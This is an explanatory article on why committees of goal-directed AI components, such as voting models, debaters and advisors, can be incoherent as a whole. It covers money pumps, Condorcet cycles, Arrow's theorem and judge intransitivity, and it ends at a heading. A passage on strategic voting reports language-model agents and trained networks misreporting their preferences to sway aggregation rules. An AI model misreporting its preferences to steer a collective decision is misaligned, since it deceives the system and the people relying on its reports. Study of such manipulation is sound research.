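# When goal-directed AI components form a system less coherent than its parts

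## Components, composites and what coherence means

Engineers often build AI systems out of several parts, each with its own job, such as models that vote on an answer, forecasters that each take one question, or two debaters that argue opposite sides before a judge. Even if each part pursues its goal consistently, the whole system may choose or predict in ways that no single goal or set of beliefs could explain. Much of the theory comes from economists and voting theorists, who encountered this problem in committees and markets long before anyone encountered it in software.

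Two thermostats in one room are a simple example of the effect. One turns on a heater whenever the room is below 22 degrees Celsius, and the other turns on a cooler whenever it is above 18. Between 18 and 22 degrees, both machines run at once. If they are equally strong, the cooler removes the heat that the heater adds, and the room stays at the temperature it would have had with both switched off. The power they use serves neither goal. Yet if the heater alone stopped, the cooler would pull the room down to 18, further from the heater's goal, and the cooler has the same problem in reverse.

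Real buildings have this fault. *Control Freak* (Ellis, 2019), a column for building engineers, gives the example of a heating set point of 74 degrees Fahrenheit and a cooling set point of 72. Both valves open fully, and the room probably settles at neither temperature. Most control systems prevent this with a "dead band". The operator picks one temperature, and the software puts the heating set point a degree below it and the cooling set point a degree above. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States lists "fighting" units that serve the same space among the things to eliminate when operators re-tune a building.

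A *component* is one goal-directed part of a larger system, such as a single model, debater or trader. A *composite* is the whole system, made of the components and an *aggregation rule*, which turns their preferences, votes or forecasts into the composite's output. In the room, the air aggregates by adding up the flows of heat, though nobody designed it as a rule. In software the rule is usually explicit. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies systems that learn from numerical rewards and split one task among several "advisors". Each advisor sends a score for every available action to an aggregator, which selects one action based on all the scores.

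*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a way to compute how goal-directed a component is from its policy, the rule that gives an action for every situation. The method compares two explanations of how the policy arose. The first is that someone drew a reward function at random and solved for a near-optimal policy, and the second is that someone drew the policy itself at random. The better the first explanation fits relative to the second, the more goal-directed the policy. In toy environments with ten states, the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in a state that led straight back to itself, which goal-directed policies did less often.

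### What an observer has to settle first

A system is *coherent* if one stable ranking of outcomes could explain its choices, or if one probability distribution could explain its beliefs. To apply this definition, an analyst has to decide where the system ends, which outcomes to list, and which choices to examine. Whether the same hardware counts as coherent can depend on these decisions.

Whether a system is coherent can depend on where we draw its boundary. The heater and its thermostat are coherent on their own, but the system that includes both machines is not. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give an example from machine learning. An observer of a learning algorithm that runs on a neural network may draw the boundary around the entire network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the best policy for the "agent" can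 change with that choice. They conclude that agency is relative to a frame of reference. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. The objection has less force against coherence, because two people who draw the boundary differently are asking about two different systems, and each question can have a definite answer.

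The list of outcomes matters just as much. If it includes only temperature, the thermostats waste nothing, because 20 degrees with both machines on is the same outcome as 20 degrees with both off. The waste appears only when the list also includes power use. Extra detail can also remove an apparent conflict. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on modelling one system as several agents, describes a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. This preference reverses if the outcomes are cities, but not if they are whole routes.

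This move can go too far. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Some utility function rates exactly those twitches above everything else, so the creature maximizes that function. Abel and colleagues similarly point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. Calling a system incoherent therefore means something only if somebody has fixed the list of outcomes beforehand, for reasons other than making the system look coherent.

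An inspector who visits on hot days finds no fault in the cooling system. Only the cooler runs at 25 degrees and only the heater runs at 15, so the two conflict only at temperatures in between. Testers of AI systems face the same difficulty. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that individually valid outputs can contradict each other in combination, and that testing the components separately cannot find this defect because it arises only when the outputs are combined.

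### Rankings and utility functions

Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for "at least as good as". In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler describes these two conditions as the core of the model of rationality that has dominated economic theory since shortly after the Second World War.

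Completeness and transitivity matter because, for a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy both. A *utility function* assigns each option a number so that the chooser always prefers the option with the higher number. To construct one from complete and transitive preferences, we can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If the chooser prefers tea to coffee, then by transitivity tea is at least as good as everything that coffee is at least as good as. Tea's count also includes tea itself, which coffee's does not, so tea scores higher. Two options between which the chooser is indifferent get the same score. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and their ordering is transitive, so preferences that follow numbers must be complete and transitive.

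Infinite lists need a further technical condition. When the options include gambles, the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern add two more conditions. Small changes in probability must not make preferences jump, and mixing two gambles with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them. The chooser then maximizes expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability. Abel and Ho (2026) stress in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a single utility, such as 4.3, has no meaning by itself. Doubling every utility, or adding five to all of them, changes no preference.

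Composites can break either condition. Majority voting can produce cycles even when every voter's preferences are transitive, and vetoes can produce *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. An unranked pair, or *preference gap*, is easily confused with indifference, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will choose tea with a biscuit over plain coffee, while someone with a preference gap may still be unable to rank the two. Mandler observes that improving one of two incomparable options need not make it preferable to the other. A gap rules out a utility function, but Mandler denies that it is irrational and argues that people who cannot rank their options often protect their interests by sticking with what they have.

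### Sure losses and missed gains

A common claim is that a chooser without a utility function throws away resources. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* collects several of the usual versions of this claim and disputes them. "Throws away resources" covers two failures, and a system can suffer the milder one without the more serious one.

The more serious is the *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the chooser but together leave it with a sure loss. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. They start with tea, pay a penny to swap it for water, another to swap the water for coffee and a third to swap the coffee for tea. They now have tea again but are three pence poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

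A *missed sure gain* is milder. The chooser ends with one outcome when another, better by its own standards, was available. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* gives the usual technical version, the dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and does strictly better in at least one situation. Suppose a chooser has plain tea, has a gap between tea and coffee, prefers tea with a biscuit to plain tea, and never swaps without a definite preference. A trader offers coffee for the tea, and then tea with a biscuit for the coffee. The chooser declines the first swap and keeps the plain tea. No trader can take money from this chooser, however often they try, but it has missed the tea with a biscuit that it could have had by making both swaps.

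Anyone who loses money to a money pump has also missed a sure gain, since they would have been better off refusing every trade. The tea drinker shows that an agent can miss a sure gain without being money-pumped. So, without more premises, an argument that competition or training will weed out systems that can be money-pumped gives little reason to think it will also weed out those that only miss sure gains.

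Similarly, beliefs are coherent if a single probability distribution fits them all. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), one component of an AI system gives a Republican win a probability of 0.6, and another gives a Democratic win a probability of 0.6. Each figure is coherent alone, since it leaves 0.4 for the other party. But if exactly one of the two parties must win, the probabilities must sum to 1, and these sum to 1.2. If the composite uses these figures as prices for tickets that pay 1 if the named party wins, a bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.20 and pay back exactly 1, for a sure profit of 0.20. This is a *Dutch book*, the equivalent of a money pump for beliefs. Kotawala also measures how incoherent a composite is by the distance from its probabilities to the nearest ones that some distribution could produce. Here the nearest are 0.5 and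 0.5, at a distance of about 0.14.

### Faults that look similar

The fault in the room with two thermostats can occur even when the sensors are accurate, the switches work, and each setting is exactly what its installer intended. It therefore differs from three faults that a single heater can have. A heater whose sensor reads two degrees low makes the same error every time. A heater with a loose switch behaves differently from hour to hour under the same conditions. A heater set to 30 by mistake is coherent but pursues a goal its owner did not want.

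Researchers use the word "incoherence" for more than one of these. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a model many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into a part that is consistent (bias) and a part that varies from run to run (variance). They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, among others, that share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. A chooser that loses three pence by going round the cycle of tea, coffee and water would have no variance if it went round the same way every time, so it would not be incoherent in this sense.

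The remedies differ too. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answer probabilities from several runs of o4-mini, in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change. Averaging cancels noise around a common tendency, but this gives no reason to expect components with different goals to form a system with one goal.

### Combining goals and combining behaviours

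Abel and Ho illustrate the point with a rat. In one situation its goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one; in another, the same big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best path. Averaging the two paths might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals first and then finding the best path lets the rat collect all three. Behaviour that is rational for each goal separately does not, in general, combine into behaviour that is rational for both.

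Combining the thermostats' behaviours leaves two machines running against each other. A dead band acts on their settings instead, before either valve moves.

Laroche and colleagues show that a composite can go wrong in this way even when its aggregator adds up scores correctly. Suppose one advisor gets a reward of 1 for reaching food, the other gets 1 for reaching water, and the episode ends when the system reaches either. A reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value. Each advisor scores actions as if it would control every later move, so it rates standing still at 0.9 because it could collect its reward on the next turn. When the aggregator adds the scores, food gets 1, water gets 1, and standing still gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. The system therefore stands still, and the same calculation keeps it there on every later turn. With equal rewards, this happens whenever the discount factor is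 above 0.5. Laroche and colleagues compare the system to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies between food and drink because it cannot choose. Random tie-breaking would not help here, however, because standing still scores higher than either alternative. The composite misses a sure gain and stays in the kind of self-repeating state that Xu and Rivera found to be rarer in goal-directed policies.

The fix is to make each advisor score actions by what the aggregator will actually do next. The composite then reaches the true optimum if every advisor trains on the full state of the problem. That condition is hard to meet, because tasks are usually split when the full state is too big, and even the small maze game used in the tests had about 10^28 states. The method scored well in that game with partial information, but the guarantee no longer applied. *Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*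 (Zahavy, Hasidim and colleagues, 2019) starts from ready-made policies, each the best for one part of a summed reward, and proves guarantees for combining them. Its results cover only deterministic environments with collectible rewards. Even there, simple rules that use only the current state have a better worst case if they are partly random.

Coherent components do sometimes form a coherent composite. If one component always decides, the composite has that component's ranking. The same holds for beliefs, where Kotawala's distance falls to zero when a single coherent component answers every question. If all the components rank the outcomes identically and the aggregation rule follows unanimous rankings, the composite has that ranking too. Laroche and colleagues add a partial case, in which the standstill cannot occur because no action ever sets any advisor back by more than a lost turn.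 Some scheduling problems meet that condition, but navigation does not, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

Identical goals do not guarantee coherence when the rule combines actions. Ellis considers a room with the heating and cooling set points both at 72 degrees Fahrenheit. The heating coil overshoots, the cooling valve opens to compensate and undershoots, and the heating starts again. The room stays near 72, but the system wastes energy and wears out its valves.

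## Majority voting and preference cycles

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most existing systems that combine several language models settle disagreements by majority vote, by appeal to a judge, or by discussion until nobody objects. A majority vote between two options always gives a clear answer if the number of voters is odd. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that with three options, majority voting can make a system inconsistent even when each of its components is consistent.

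### Three models and three plans

Suppose three models rank three plans as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | B | C |
| Model 2 | B | C | A |
| Model 3 | C | A | B |

Models 1 and 3 prefer A to B, models 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and models 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, which no utility function can fit. Averaging the pairwise preferences produces the same cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the same three rankings and scores each rater's preference on each pair as +1 or −1. The averages are +1/3 for A over B, +1/3 for B over C and +1/3 for C over A.

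A trader can now run a money pump on the committee by charging a small fee for each swap. The committee starts with plan A. Models 2 and 3 vote to swap A for C, models 1 and 2 vote to swap C for B, and models 1 and 3 vote to swap B for A. The committee has plan A again but has paid three fees. Each model followed its own ranking in every vote and supported two of the three swaps, yet all three models would rather have plan A without having paid the fees.

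This pump works only if the models treat each swap as the last one. If they know all three offers in advance and reason backwards, they see that they would accept the third swap, so moving from C to B means ending up with A. A majority prefers C to A, so the committee refuses the second swap and stops at C, having paid one fee. Foresight limits the loss, but the majorities still cycle, and whoever sets the order of votes can exploit that. In a knockout, the plan left out of the first vote always wins, because it beats the winner of that vote. For example, if the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The organizer can therefore get any of the three plans chosen without changing any model's ranking.

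### How often majorities cycle

Suppose each model is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others. Take the first model's ranking to be A, B, C. A cycle then requires both other models to prefer C to A, at least one to prefer A to B, and at least one to prefer B to C. This happens only when one ranks B, C, A and the other ranks C, A, B, which accounts for 2 of the 36 combinations of their rankings, or 1 in 18.

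Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, use a formula that covers any odd number of voters. It gives the chance of a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Imagine that each voter gives each option a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the options by score. If option A's scores from three voters are u₁, u₂ and u₃, then u₁ is also the probability that the first voter ranks A above a given rival. A beats that rival by a majority with probability

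W = u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃ − 2u₁u₂u₃

and beats two rivals with probability W². The average of W² over all possible scores is 17/54. Any of the three options could be the winner, so the chance that there is one is 3 × 17/54 = 17/18, which leaves 1/18 for a cycle.

Adding voters makes cycles more likely, but the chance levels off. For three options, it approaches about 8.8%, a limit that Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated in 1952. In a very large electorate, the majority margins of A over B and of A over C behave like two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 1/3. A beats both with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 0.304. The same is true of B and C, so the chance that one option beats both others is three times that, or about 0.912, and the remaining 8.8% is the chance of a cycle.

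Adding options matters more. Kim and Shin prove that, for odd electorates of at least three, each extra option lowers the chance of a Condorcet winner. With three voters and four options, the formula gives a 1 in 9 chance that there is none. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three voters the chance of a winner shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of options. It also proves that the chance of at least one cycle among the options approaches certainty exponentially fast as options are added. Both results still hold when some options are more popular than others, as long as the popularity weights stay within fixed bounds. Under these conditions, a committee that compares thousands of possible answers is much less likely to have a Condorcet winner than one that chooses among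 three plans.

Real voters do not rank options at random. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States. Only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one, although some of the rest may be ties, which are common in small polls.

Majority votes among AI models may produce fewer cycles than votes among random rankings, because the models tend to agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine model judges from seven families and estimated that their votes together carried about as much information as two independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), nine models chose between patients for a transplant, and the same one of eight patient profiles came first for all nine. A majority vote among those models would have a clear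 winner, however much they disagreed about the other seven profiles.

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 count cycles in committees of models that rank options, likely in part because most committees vote for a single answer, which hides the cycle. In the example above, each plan would get one vote and the result would look like an ordinary tie. The nearest studies treat scoring methods as the voters and models as the options. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in results from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, using measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. However, a subject counted as cyclic if any of 20 possible trios of measures produced a cycle among any three models. This made cycles easy to find, so the figure is not evidence that they are common. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found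 no cycles, but compared only four models on one dataset of 253 items. Neither result gives a rate for committees of goal-directed models.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one aggregation rule, and a designer might look for another that always returns a ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that any such rule must give up something else. His theorem applies to a finite committee of two or more components and at least three options. It says that no aggregation rule can satisfy all of these premises:

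1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule accepts every combination of complete and transitive rankings that the components might hold.
2. *Collective rationality.* The composite's preferences are always complete and transitive too.
3. *Pareto condition.* If every component prefers X to Y, the composite prefers X to Y.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The composite's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each component ranks X against Y.
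5. *Non-dictatorship.* No component is such that the composite prefers X to Y whenever that component does, for every pair and whatever the others prefer.

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) notes that majority voting on each pair satisfies the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship. It fails because it produces no ranking for some combinations of individual rankings, such as the one in the table above.

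A standard proof shows that the first four premises together imply that one component is a dictator. A group of components is *decisive* for X over Y if the composite prefers X to Y whenever every member of the group does, whatever the rest prefer. The Pareto condition makes the full committee decisive for every pair.

A group that can decide one pair of options against everyone else's opposition can decide every pair. Suppose the composite prefers A to B whenever the group does and everyone outside it prefers B to A. Let the group rank A, B, C in that order, and let everyone outside put B above both A and C. The composite then prefers A to B by assumption, and B to C because everyone prefers B to C. By transitivity it prefers A to C. The outsiders could have ranked A and C either way, and by independence the composite's ranking of A and C depends only on how its members rank those two. The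 group is therefore decisive for A over C. Similar steps show that it is decisive for every pair.

Next, a decisive group with more than one member always contains a smaller decisive group. The proof splits the group into two parts and gives the committee Condorcet's rankings. The first part ranks A, B, C, the second ranks B, C, A, and everyone else ranks C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the composite does too. If the composite also prefers A to C, it shares that preference with the first part alone. Otherwise, it ranks C at least as high as A, so by transitivity it prefers B to A, as only the second part does. Either way, the composite adopts one part's preference on a pair where everyone else has the opposite preference, so by the previous step that part is decisive for every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive component, which is a dictator.

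Tillmann's conclusion that no optimal way for models to reach decisions exists goes further than the theorem. Arrow's premises require a rule to behave well for every possible combination of rankings, but a particular committee may never encounter the combinations on which the rule fails. The theorem also concerns conflicting preferences. When the models are looking for the one correct answer to a factual question, accuracy is usually a better test of the rule than Arrow's premises.

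### What a designer gives up

The mildest change is to accept only some rankings. The economist Duncan Black showed that majorities cannot cycle if the options lie on a line and every voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite. If the three plans run from cautious (A) through moderate (B) to bold (C), this condition allows four of the six rankings and excludes the two that put the moderate plan last. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Model 3 breaks the condition because it ranks the plans C, A, B. Putting a different plan in the middle would not help, because whichever plan is there, some model ranks it last. A designer who relies on Black's condition must either know that the components will judge plans on a single scale, which is hard to guarantee when plans differ in cost, speed and risk, or throw out rankings that do not fit, which means ignoring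 a component's preferences.

Scoring rules work with any set of rankings but violate independence. Under Borda's rule with three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. The totals always rank the options, although in the three-model example the plans tie at three points each. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the violation with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five put blue first. Without green, blue wins by three votes to two. On a committee whose members can propose options, red's supporters could therefore win by proposing green, which is nobody's first choice.

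This may happen less in practice than the theorem allows. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) removed candidates one at a time from 1,070 Scottish local elections and measured how much the ranking of the remaining candidates changed. Of the five voting rules they tested, Borda's rule changed the ranking least. They also cite the economist Eric Maskin, who weakens independence so that the number of options a voter places between X and Y can indicate how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. This weaker condition can be used to single out Borda's rule.

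Borda's rule stops the money pump only if the committee scores the whole list of plans once and sticks to the result. If it scores just the two plans in each offer, the plan that more members prefer wins, as in majority voting, and the trader can collect the same three fees.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method for training language models on human judgments, has a similar weakness. Developers fit a single reward score to many people's comparisons of answers, then train the model to earn a high score. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that the standard version of this method ranks answers as Borda's rule would, so adding a green option can change whether the model learns to answer red or blue. Liu and colleagues show that a reward score can represent majority preferences between answers if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

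Other rules choose the ranking closest to the ballots. The Kemeny–Young rule measures closeness by counting pairwise disagreements and picks the ranking with the fewest. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), where models ranked one another's answers, this rule matched human rankings better and more consistently than the other rules tested. However, the rule also gives up independence, and it cannot separate the plans in Condorcet's example. Each of the three ballots there has four disagreements with the other two, so a tie-break has to decide.

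A designer might instead ask the components for utilities and add them up. Arrow's theorem does not cover this rule, because the rule uses more than rankings. But doubling all of one component's utilities, which leaves its preferences unchanged, doubles its weight in the total. The designer must therefore choose a common scale, and the components' preferences do not determine which one.

Letting one component decide satisfies every premise except non-dictatorship. A judge that reads the other models' arguments and then chooses is a dictator in Arrow's sense, even if the arguments often change its choice. The designer gives up the protection that several votes offer against one component's mistakes or unwanted goals. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (2024) compares methods for committees of language models, including three dictatorial rules,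 one of them "misinformed".

Another approach is to choose by lottery instead of always giving the same answer. A *maximal lottery* assigns a probability to each option so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority votes. Let M be a table in which each entry is the number of voters who prefer the row option to the column option, minus the number who prefer the reverse. A lottery p is maximal if pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. Finding p means solving a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option has the majority wins the margin from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. In the three-model example, each plan gets 1/3, as in rock, paper, scissors.

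When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the lottery gives the plans different probabilities. Suppose two models rank three plans in the order A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by five. In a cycle of three, each plan's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/9, B gets 5/9 and C gets 1/9. The lottery's average margin against any single plan is zero.

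Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions for lotteries. They also prove that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method in which two models compete to give the answer people prefer, approximates this rule. The drawback is that a committee can choose different plans on different days even if its members' rankings stay the same. One time in nine, the committee above would choose C, although six of its nine members prefer B to C. The lottery also doesn't remove the cycle. When only two plans are on offer, it always selects the one the majority prefers, so a committee that votes on each swap separately still loses the same three fees.

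A designer could also keep the other premises and let the composite leave some pairs of options unranked, as committees with vetoes do. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds the same structure beyond rankings, in majority votes on logically linked questions.

All of these rules depend on components reporting their true rankings, and goal-directed components may have a reason not to. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three options can win, every rule that always picks one winner without chance either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting. In the colour example, suppose ties go to blue. If one of the three blue supporters reports blue, green, red instead of blue, red, green, red drops to 6 points, level with blue, and blue wins. Whether AI components would find such moves depends on the rule and on what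 they know. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes. With limited information about the other voters, the networks found Borda's rule comparatively easy to exploit and instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round, comparatively hard. The 2026 paper also introduces a test of 600 small elections for language models, but so far it reports only baselines, such as random ballots, which found a beneficial misreport in 22% of the elections where one existed. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language models ranked potential partners and a set procedure matched them. Under one procedure, the Boston mechanism, the models that misreported got partners they liked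 better but left other agents worse off. Under a more complicated one, misreporting often backfired. A committee's output may therefore reflect strategic reports rather than its components' goals, so even a coherent ranking may summarize those goals poorly.

### Several orderings inside one model

Choosing one model as the judge guarantees coherence only if that model's own choices are coherent, and often they are not. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo made intransitive judgments, generally more often when the models it judged were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that the chance of a cycle in their choices fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on one of its two sets of questions. Part of this trend came from weaker models that tended to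 pick whichever option appeared in a certain position. Without the models with a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60.

Such cycles could come from noise around one ranking or, like Condorcet's, from several consistent rankings, with different ones applying at different times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. In two tasks, the models judged which of two jokes was funnier, or which of two people a runaway car should hit, using cases from the Moral Machine study. The other two tasks had correct answers and asked which of two US cities has more people, or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task many times, with four prompt wordings, both presentation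 orders and random letters as labels.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the answers. In such a ranking, each item has a hidden score, each comparison adds independent random noise to the two scores, and the item with the higher total wins. If an AI model following this kind of ranking picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. They measured the average shortfall from this standard across all trios of items and compared it with the shortfalls in 1,000 simulated datasets where a single ranking did govern the choices. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all cases, and the excess remained when they analyzed each wording and order of presentation separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over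 an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

They then fitted a model with up to five hidden rankings. For each comparison, the fitted model draws one ranking at random according to its weight. With probability α, a fair coin flip decides the result. Otherwise, the result follows the Bradley–Terry formula using that ranking's scores, so an item with score θᵢ beats an item with score θⱼ with probability e^θᵢ/(e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). Three equally weighted rankings like those of the three models above would make A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each about two thirds of the time, if the scores were far apart and coin flips rare.

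Chawla and colleagues summarized each fit with an effective number of rankings, which is 1 when a single ranking has all the weight and 5 when five rankings share it equally. The table gives their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not settle properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
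| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Extra rankings make any model fit better, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions on pairs they had left out of the fitting. In most cases, several rankings predicted these choices at least as well as one. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

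Differences between rankings reflect different values in some tasks and confusion in others. Human answers to the Moral Machine cases split into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, prioritizes children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, prioritizes doctors, executives and other high-status people who obey the law. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the first. On city populations, however, the differences reflect confusion. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

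Chawla and colleagues call a language model a "parliament of thoughts", but their evidence does not show that a model contains several goal-directed components. The rankings are statistical summaries of choices, and Chawla and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusions about mechanisms inside the model. Nobody has yet checked the rankings against the models' internal activity or written reasoning. Noise that affects several comparisons in the same way could produce similar patterns, and the method cannot distinguish such noise from multiple rankings. The highest counts are the least certain, since the method allowed at most five rankings and was less accurate on artificial data that contained five.

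Eight of the 28 fits put nearly all the weight on one ranking, including three of the four for Gemma 4 31B. Yet that model's Moral Machine choices failed the test for a single noisy ranking under every wording and order. Something other than the study's proposed mixture of rankings must cause this inconsistency, so an intransitive model does not necessarily work like a committee whose members rank the options differently.

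## Votes and forecasts on linked questions

Majority voting can also produce contradictions when committee members answer yes-or-no questions instead of ranking options. Suppose three models review a change to a computer program. They vote on whether the change fixes the bug (p), whether it leaves everything else working (q), and whether it does both (p and q), in which case they should accept it.

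| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's answers are consistent, but the committee accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". This is the *discursive dilemma*, also called the doctrinal paradox because it first drew attention in the study of courts. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, describes *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether to revise a trial. The law required a revision if the defendant's confession was coerced and had also affected the outcome. Three of the nine justices voted in the pattern above.

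The pattern is Condorcet's cycle in another form. Grandi shows this by turning each ranking into yes-or-no answers about whether A ranks above B, B above C, and A above C. The rows of the table are the answers of three voters. The voter who ranks the options A, B, C answers yes, yes, yes. The one who ranks them C, A, B answers yes, no, no, and the one who ranks them B, C, A answers no, yes, no.

Grandi also proves that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting is safe for exactly those links between questions that reduce to conditions of the form "at least one of these two statements is true". Any two majorities share at least one voter, so if majorities rejected both statements, some voter must have rejected both and broken the condition. "If the temperature is above 30, it is above 20" is safe because it means that either the temperature is not above 30 or it is above 20. The code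 review has a condition with three statements, at least one of which must be true: "not p", "not q" and "p and q". Each model accepts a different one and rejects the other two, so every statement loses by two votes to one.

### How often the contradiction arises

Suppose each model answers p and q by tossing two fair coins, then works out "p and q" correctly. With three models, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9%, produce a contradiction in which the majority accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q". The chance approaches 25% as the committee grows. In a very large committee, p and q each win a majority about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the models accept both, so the majority almost always rejects "p and q".

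The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If each model accepts p with probability 0.6 and q with probability 0.6, independently, a large committee deciding by majority vote will almost certainly accept both. But only about 36% of its models will accept "p and q", so the committee will almost certainly contradict itself by rejecting it. If both probabilities are 0.8, about 64% of the models will accept "p and q", and the contradiction almost never occurs. The change comes at about 0.71, the square root of one half.

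Liu and Xia (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*. They let an adversary choose each voter's probabilities from a fixed set, and they allow any logical rule that derives a conclusion from premises. Under mild conditions, the adversary's highest achievable chance of a contradiction is zero, shrinks exponentially with the number of voters, shrinks as one over the square root of that number, or does not shrink. Enlarging a committee therefore makes a contradiction less likely only if the probabilities of its members' answers fall in a favourable range.

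### The List–Pettit theorem

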